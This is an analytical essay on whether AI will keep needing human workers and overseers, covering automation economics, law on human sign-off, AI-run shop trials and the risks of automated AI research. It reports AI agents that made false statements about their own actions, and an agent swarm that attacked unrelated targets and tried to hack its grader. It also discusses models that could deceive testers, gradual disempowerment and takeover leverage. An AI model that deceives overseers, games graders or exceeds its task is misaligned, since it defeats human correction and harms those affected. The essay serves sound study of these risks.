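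Customers' preference for human workers also protects only the work they notice. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm where people make and serve the coffee while Mona, an AI agent from Andon Labs, hires the staff and orders the supplies. A customer who insists on a human barista may not care who plans the barista's shifts. This preference could therefore keep many people employed while AI systems manage them.

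### Demand without wages

A common objection to full automation is that machines don't buy anything, so firms that replace their workers will run out of customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a version of this worry. In the model, firms can all see that layoffs reduce spending, but competition still leads them to automate too much.

Suppose seven identical firms each pay workers $100 a day, and AI can do each job for $30. Automating a job saves $70. The worker who loses it replaces 30% of the lost pay from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. But the firms share the industry's sales equally, so the firm that automates loses only $5 of that.

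Fitting AI into the work also gets harder as a firm automates more. Suppose it costs almost nothing a day for the easiest job and rises steadily to $100 for the hardest. The model then gives

share of jobs each firm automates = (saving − sales lost ÷ number of firms) ÷ integration cost of the hardest job

share that would maximise the firms' combined profit = (saving − sales lost) ÷ integration cost of the hardest job

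| | Each firm decides alone | All seven decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per automated job | $70 | $70 |
| Lost sales that the decision takes into account | $5 | $35 |
| Share of jobs automated | 65% | 35% |
| Rise in profit per original job, compared with no automation | $1.63 | $6.13 |

Each firm would be better off if all seven stopped automating at 35%. But a firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would miss the savings from automating further. With more firms, each bears less of the loss it causes, so it automates more. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would choose 35%.

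The outcome can be worse. If displaced workers replaced none of their lost income and would have spent all of it on the industry's products, each automated job would save its firm $70 a day and cost the industry $100 a day in sales. With no integration costs, every firm would still automate every job, and each would end up $30 a day worse off per job than if nobody had automated.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would not change the firms' choice, because it adds the same amount to spending however many jobs they automate. A tax on profits would not change it either. Retraining helps by raising displaced workers' incomes, but if those workers moved into better-paid jobs than before, firms would automate too little. A tax on each automated job would correct the problem completely. In the seven-firm example, the tax would be $30 a day, equal to the sales that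 rivals lose.

The model gives a plausible reason for firms to automate more than is good for them, although the size of the effect depends on invented numbers. It does not show that an automated economy needs people who earn wages. The two economists' equation for demand includes a constant, A, for spending from outside the industry or from capital income. If every worker lost all their income, sales would fall to A, which the economists assume is above zero, even though their introduction describes a limit of "boundless productivity and zero demand". They also point out that when AI raises output, prices fall, so the same spending buys more.

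In a whole economy, the constant could stand for several kinds of buyer. Owners can spend their dividends, and governments can spend tax revenue or give it to people without jobs. Firms also buy from each other. For example, a mine can sell copper to a robot factory and buy robots from it. Binder's fastest-growing economy reinvests everything it makes.

Production doesn't stop when it becomes pointless. A defender of the first premise may be right that copper and robots are worthwhile only if somebody eventually enjoys what they produce, but a government preparing for war, or an owner who wants the largest possible fleet of rockets, could still keep the mine and the factory busy for decades. Such an economy needs somebody with money and a goal, and whether that has to be a person is a question about ownership and law.

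### Who owns and who signs

Even today, people do not own every firm in the ordinary sense. For example, a foundation with no owners controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. People still sit on its board and appoint managers, so they have authority without ownership. The second premise therefore depends on rules about who may run an organisation.

Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be human. British law requires a company to have at least one human director. A company run entirely by software would break these rules, but a company with one human director who always follows the software's advice might not.

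Requiring a person to sign a decision is different from requiring them to make it. Suppose a retailer's AI manager recommends 200 dismissals a month, and the law doesn't allow software alone to dismiss anybody. The retailer assigns one official to review them all in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. She sees only the AI's summary and must write a report whenever she disagrees. She signs every dismissal, but in practice the process is close to automated. If she had an hour for each case, could talk to the worker, and faced no extra work or penalty for disagreeing, her signature would be much better evidence that she had made the decision.

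European law tries to require more than nominal human approval. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk systems, which include many used to manage workers, to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by software. Under regulators' guidance, token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this rule.

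These requirements are harder to check than a signature. An official who has never overruled the AI may be careless, or the AI may never have been wrong. An inspector could learn more by adding a few recommendations known to be bad to the AI's own and counting how many the official rejects.

The third premise, about responsibility, is weaker than it sounds. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer of the AI-run café got food poisoning. The law can make the company or its owners pay. But people can be liable for something they didn't decide, as a dog's owner may be when the dog bites someone. Liability gives owners a reason to supervise the system, and they will if supervision costs less than the damages or the insurance. If it costs more, they may buy the insurance and leave the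 system alone.

Lawmakers already let companies, which are not human, own property and sign contracts. They could also give AI systems similar rights. This may be unwise or unlikely, but nothing in engineering or economics rules it out.

### Three AI-run businesses

The trials at Andon Labs show how these roles divide in practice. The first began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025, a year before Luna opened Andon Market. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran it for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices, deciding when to reorder and answering customers. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge. They also acted as the wholesaler, without making this clear to Claudius.

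Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it asked customers to send money to an account it had made up. It gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. It once claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

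The second round, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Some of the improvement may have come because customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

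Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave Claudius a second agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. One AI system can supervise another, but it adds little protection if both make the same mistakes.

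People still carried the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before making a purchase. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

Andon Market gave an agent, Luna, a real lease and real employees. etailment reports that Luna had a little over $60,000 of its original $100,000 left by September 2026. According to *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, Luna made false statements about what it had done and mistakenly tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan.

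Accounts of Luna as a boss differ. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna gave the worker it later dismissed a series of warnings and extra training over several months. etailment reports that 27 late arrivals at the shop brought no warning. Either way, Luna was slow to act. Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. Besides signing, the people at Andon Labs raised the question that led to the dismissal.

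The café in Stockholm opened in April 2026. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which goes against Swedish workplace norms.

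Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Kenh14, a Vietnamese news site, offers one explanation in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). Mona stopped ordering fresh food in the summer because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. A barista said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found almost nothing to eat and left.

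These experiments are small, and some of the customers came for the novelty or to trick the agent, so they provide little evidence of what better systems could do. But they help to separate the reasons for keeping people involved. Better robots could stack the shelves, and better agents would need rescuing less often, as Claudius apparently did in its second round. At Andon Market, by contrast, Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. It could keep that policy however good Luna became, or drop it at any time within the limits of the law.

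### Human involvement as a design choice

If people can choose how far to involve themselves, whether AI systems will always work in a human context depends partly on what we decide to build. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, another computer scientist, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control. They compare it with electricity and the internet, and expect it to spread through the economy over decades. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of human work. This control includes audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do, as well as approving outputs.

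Their essay presents this view as a description of AI today, a prediction and a recommendation. The recommendation could be right even if the prediction is wrong, because people may have good reasons to keep control of a technology even if it makes giving up control easy. The description fits the shop trials fairly well, since much of Claudius's improvement came from ordinary procedures.

Unger and Narayanan turn the recommendation into a research programme. They think computer scientists put too much effort into replacing people and too little into helping them work with machines, partly because of economic incentives and the culture of the field. Among other things, they propose "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and uncertainties so that a person can correct them as they work. If coding agents produced only finished programs that no engineer could read, they argue,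 engineers would find it much harder to work with the agents, and the agents would be more likely to replace them.

White-box agents need records of how people work as well as what they produce. Software has such records because programmers have published so much of their code along with its history, but law and medicine mostly lack them. Unger and Narayanan admit that companies are already collecting this kind of data to automate the work. A record of how a lawyer drafts a contract could help train an agent to work with her or to replace her.

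They also want agents that are fast enough for conversation. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would delegate work to them rather than talk it through. Finally, they want people to be able to steer an agent while it works, rather than give it instructions and inspect the result.

With such a design, Mona might have told the baristas that it planned to stop ordering fresh food because of waste, and one of them could have replied that lunch customers came for the food. The café might then have ordered fewer pastries instead of none. Human judgement would have been more useful but not necessary, because a better agent might have foreseen the problem itself.

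### The pressure to delegate

According to Business Today, Andon Labs' founders believe that keeping people in the loop will not work at scale, so they focus on how to align the AI systems they expect to eventually run things on their own. "Our vision is to automate everything, every part of the organization," Petersson said in a podcast quoted in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The founders say they run their trials because this future is coming anyway. They have an interest in that forecast, since their business is testing such systems.

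Competition gives the forecast some support. A shop that doesn't pay a person to review every order has lower costs than a rival that does, provided its AI makes few expensive mistakes. Competing shops may also prefer a harsher AI manager. Petersson likes the way Luna treats the staff, but etailment reports that he also pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money.

Human review also becomes poorer value as AI gets better. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon's finding that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Part of the reason is that when mistakes are rarer, a firm pays for more checks to find each one. If each check costs $2 and always catches a mistake, the firm spends an average of $20 per mistake found when one decision in ten is wrong, and $20,000 when one in 10,000 is wrong. If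 a typical mistake costs $500, checking is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, unless a few of the mistakes are disastrous.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. The café supports this so far. But their argument holds only while delegation loses money. If a later version of Mona ran a profitable café without help, owners would need another reason to pay to keep people in charge.

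Law can supply that reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model is about layoffs, not who makes decisions, but one of its lessons applies here. A firm that holds back alone loses money to its rivals, and every member of a voluntary agreement has a reason to cheat. A rule that binds every firm removes the advantage of cheating. If every shop in a city must give a person an hour to consider each dismissal, no shop gains by skipping the review, as long as inspectors can tell a real review from a mere signature.

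The rule is harder to maintain when it doesn't cover a business's rivals. A café in Stockholm competes mainly with other cafés in Stockholm, so a Swedish law would cover nearly all of them. But an online bookshop competes with sellers in other countries, whose AI managers might answer to nobody. Sweden could require foreign sellers to follow the same rule if they want Swedish customers, but its inspectors would have to find out who really makes the decisions in an office abroad.

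## What the answer means for control of advanced AI

While AI works inside a human economy, people have many ways to correct a system that goes wrong. A power company can cut off a data centre, a manager can refuse a purchase, a court can freeze a bank account, and technicians can decline to install more chips. If AI became the dominant layer of the economy, other machines would do most of the supplying and approving, and people would have fewer chances to intervene. Whether machines will always need people therefore matters for safety as well as for wages and growth.

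### Gradual disempowerment

Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover, in which AI systems outwit people and seize control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route on which no AI system ever has to rebel. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
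2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. AI that replaces this work and thought weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where these institutions already reward harm, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others.
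6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Buying a cup of coffee illustrates the second step. A customer can get one because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work. None of these people has to care about her. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this kind of protection because we have never seen an economy without it.

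States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that wants a skilled workforce has a reason to pay for schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to grant political rights. Suppose every $1 a government spends on schools eventually brings in $1.20 in taxes, because educated people earn more. If machines do most of the work and the return falls to 10 cents, the government may still fund schools because voters want them or because it is right, but it no longer profits from doing so.

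The closest thing to a real test is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Because its government needs less tax from citizens, it can ignore them more, and it can use the oil or similar income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read. In 2023, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine took on an erratic and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of text could then make other companies' models behave the same way. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce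 it easily.

The fifth step is meant to explain why these institutions would not correct each other's failures. If people lost their wages, for instance, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government for their living just as the government stopped depending on them for taxes. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against rules that protected human jobs.

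Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome and a severe one. In the mild one, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say over the economy. In the severe one, AI industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Restrepo's model, in which people keep their wages while their share of income vanishes, resembles the mild outcome.

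Two earlier writers described the economic part of this scenario. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a battery company that replaced its workers, inventor and chief executive with machines, and asked what would happen if even the shareholders and customers were no longer human. Such firms might keep trading with each other even though nobody benefited. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of companies that are run by software, trade mainly among themselves and grow too complicated for people to audit. Each pursues its own production targets, and together they use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds reasons why states and cultures might fail to stop this.

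### Whether institutions would stop serving people

Past machines also took over human work, and living standards rose. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines did narrow tasks and left other tasks to people, whereas AI may be able to do nearly all kinds of thinking. Their third step therefore depends on how the dispute over weak links turns out. If people keep some essential tasks that give them bargaining power, the step is much weaker.

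Another objection concerns the pace of AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they combine a slow loss of human influence with uninterrupted technological progress. It is reasonable to doubt this combination, because a society in which millions of people were losing their incomes might have strikes, riots or a change of government, any of which could delay the building of data centres. But people can only cause such delays while they still have the power to do so, so the objection applies better to the early stages than to the late ones.

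Institutions also serve people they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, few of whom work or fight, but pensioners vote and have allies among workers who have elderly parents or expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, people without jobs would have no such allies. Norway is a stronger counterexample, since it has been rich in oil for half a century and is still a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers. Its history suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of wealth if they are in place first, which is a reason to strengthen them early.

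Even if people notice what is happening, they may be unable to stop it. According to Kulveit and colleagues, those who resist will tend to lose. A company that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind rival states for the same reason. A law that binds every company in a country removes this pressure between companies but not between states.

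Making every AI system do as it is told would not be enough either. A company's managers might tell an obedient AI to drive a rival with more human staff out of business. But obedient AI could also help people keep control, by explaining a complicated bill to voters, spotting misconduct by officials or working out an agreement among thousands of people. Who gets good AI advice first may matter a great deal, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is more persuasive if companies and governments get it before citizens do.

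Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this. They suggest tracking it, for example by measuring how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. A high figure would not necessarily mean that humans had lost control. Andon Market would rank near the top for decisions made by AI, but its founders could close it at any time.

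### Leverage

A related argument applies to AI systems with long-term goals of their own. If such a system needs people to run power stations and repair chip factories, harming them would disrupt its own plans. It therefore has a practical reason to keep them alive and working, whatever its other goals. That reason would disappear if automated industry reached full closure. On this view, the parts that automated industry can't yet make for itself help protect people.

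An AI system's dependence on people gives some protection, but only to the people it needs, who might be a small fraction of humanity. Needing people also doesn't give the system a reason to obey them. Dairy farmers, for example, depend on their cows but control them. The system has a reason to become less dependent, by stockpiling parts or ordering more robots. Its owners may reduce its dependence anyway, since they already have a commercial reason to replace expensive technicians. The protection also works only if the system can foresee what its actions will do. An AI that causes a blackout by mistake does the same damage even if it needs the electricity.

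People can also lose their leverage over machines that still depend on them. Suppose a group of data centres needs 1,000 technicians, can run short-staffed for eight weeks, and can hire and train 100 replacements a week. If all the technicians strike, replacing them takes ten weeks, so the data centres shut down for two. Now suppose robots take over half the work. If the remaining 500 technicians all strike, replacing them takes only five weeks, so the strike doesn't shut down the data centres, even though they still need technicians to run.

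### People who rarely refuse

The leverage argument also depends on people using their power to refuse, which most work gives them little reason to do. A technician who is told to replace a cooling pump can't easily find out what the computers are doing. If she refuses alone, she may lose her job, and somebody else will replace the pump. Like the supermarket cashier's, her work is effectively automated. As long as it paid her on time, an AI system could depend on her completely without threatening her or giving her any control over it. At the café in Stockholm, Mona could not serve coffee without the baristas, but it still messaged them outside working hours.

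Human staff matter more in a crisis. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The troops did not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Soldiers nearly always obey, but a government planning to fire on a crowd has to consider that they might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues count this discretion among the things that keep states aligned with human values. An army of machines would refuse only if someone had designed it to or if it had malfunctioned.

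Replacing people with machines can make a system easier to correct. Engineers can restore a program to last week's version or fit a robot with an off switch, but they can't do either to a clerk. If a bank's staff already follow its rules as rigidly as software would, replacing them with software doesn't necessarily weaken human control, though much depends on who can change the rules and who can shut the software off.

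### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task and then stops, rather than a single agent that pursues its own goals for years. In drug development, one service might propose molecules, another predict their side effects and a third plan the experiments, while people choose the disease and decide whether to begin a trial. Drexler thought some services could also automate AI research by improving others, without any system rebuilding itself.

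In such a world, machines could do all the work while people kept authority. The rewrite of Bun came fairly close to this on a small scale. Agents worked in fixed roles, and one engineer chose the goal and decided when to merge the code.

Developers could keep the services bounded by giving each one a fixed budget of time and computing, access only to the files it needs, and no memory of earlier tasks. People could approve whatever passes from one service to the next. These limits cost money. Suppose six services take a minute each, and a person spends ten minutes checking the work at each of the five handovers. The job takes 56 minutes with checks and six without, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to connect the services directly. Customers may also prefer one agent that remembers them and can handle whatever they ask.

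A narrow assignment doesn't guarantee narrow behaviour either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), describes them as a swarm that attacked targets that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack. The swarm also tried to hack into the system that graded its performance. These agents were more general than the services Drexler had in mind, but the case still suggests that developers can't rely on instructions alone to keep agents within their task, and need physical or technical barriers such as a network that the agents can't leave.

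### When one broken link is enough

AI could do great harm without becoming the dominant layer. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Output can rise a lot only if nearly every link in the chain improves, whereas damage to one link can be very harmful.

In the weak-link formula, disrupting a task can lower output far more than automating it raises output. With ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution of one half, output rises by 11% if AI makes one task free and unlimited. Output falls by 47% if an attack cuts that task to a tenth of its former level, and falls to zero if the attack stops the task altogether.

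Jones gives the example of somebody who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The AI would not need robots, chip factories or the ability to do jobs such as running a kindergarten. So even if human work remains essential for decades, AI may not be safe during that time. The leverage argument doesn't help much either, because the attacker is a person who may not care what happens to the economy.

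The formula exaggerates how fragile an economy is because it leaves out stockpiles, backups and repair crews, which let a real economy survive the loss of a link for a while. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before anyone attacks. But they have to protect every important link, because an attacker needs to break only one.

### Taking people out of AI research

In AI research, unlike in many industries, the people who do the work are often the ones who supervise it. A researcher trying to find out why a model failed a test may be the first to notice that it has been cheating. If AI took over her job, the company would lose a supervisor as well as a worker, and a fault might pass into the next model unnoticed. This is a reason to decide deliberately whether to remove people from the process, instead of letting it happen one task at a time as each becomes cheaper to automate.

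In June 2026, Anthropic warned that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control of AI systems. In that scenario, according to Tom's Hardware, the supply of computing would set the pace of progress, and engineers would be left with oversight and verification. The plant operators Bainbridge described had much the same job, which people do badly once they are out of practice at the underlying work.

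Amodei went further in September, writing that self-improvement had begun across the industry and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all", because it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. In 2023, he saw little point in slowing down, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks. He now thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

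Later that month, 22 researchers raised similar concerns in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They were speaking for themselves and not for their employers, according to Qubit's Hungarian-language report *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced AI, and that people might have little or no oversight of this automated work.

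People would have less time and less knowledge to notice and correct faults, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), a report in Portuguese. Suppose it takes three months to discover that a model has learned to deceive its testers. If a new generation arrives once a year, there is time to fix the problem before the next one. In some of the paper's modelling, progress is ten times as fast a year and a half after full automation. A new generation would then arrive every five weeks, and two more would exist before anyone discovered the problem. If people had stopped doing the research, they also might not know where to look.

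Such speeds may not be possible. The paper itself lists obstacles, including shortages of data and computing power, and Exame reports that training a large model takes three months or more. Unless training became much faster, new generations could not arrive every five weeks.

Anthropic's automation index could not show whether its research was getting faster, but a later investigation by METR suggests that it is. Cotra (2026), a METR employee who took no part in the investigation, discusses the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and the investigators think AI is now the main reason. Outsiders can't check this properly because the published version leaves out most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

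Cotra estimates that AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from bigger computers, so if AI accounts for the whole increase, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. If the rate of improvement depends on the square root of research labour, that requires the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, she estimates about ten times as much. If this rough estimate from a simple model is right, each day a researcher spends supervising now covers about ten days' worth of work by the old standard, so human control may be weakening even before people are removed from the process.

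### Slowing down, stopping or carrying on

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research AI does and whether they use it for high-stakes decisions. They also suggest limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and having the option to shut down particular experiments. Independent auditors would work inside the companies. Qubit compares them to the government inspectors permanently stationed at American nuclear power plants. Amodei has committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, with access similar to an employee's.

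In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One possibility is that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait for its own models and has delayed training its next one by at least six weeks.

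In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to somebody driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improvement runs through six more generations of Claude. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days, and a 90-day wait at most about a year and a half. The real delay could be much shorter, because the previous model could continue the research during each wait. In Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human control, Common Dreams reports.

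Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the technology could do so much good. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it decided otherwise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

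Much of this disagreement depends on whether tests can reveal a dangerous model before it does serious damage. If they can, extra weeks of testing are valuable, and a company that sees a bad result can stop. But if a model can pass the tests while hiding what it would do later, a slower schedule may only postpone the damage.

Others doubt that companies mean to slow down at all. After Anthropic raised the idea in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accused the company of racing ahead while asking the government to save people from it, according to Outlook Business. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues more specifically that, although Anthropic hopes its lead will encourage rivals to copy its safety practices,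 that lead also encourages them to go faster. These criticisms are good reasons to want rules that outsiders can enforce, but they don't show that automated research would be safe.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some people expect AI research to become fully automated and think this could make AI harder to understand and control, while others see the use of AI in research as a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. The doubling at Anthropic makes the second view less plausible, but a single year at one company, with most of the evidence withheld, isn't enough to refute it.

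Rules meant to keep people in control could also give a few people too much control. Exame reports that the September paper warns of badly designed rules that would let a government slow down every AI company except its favourite.
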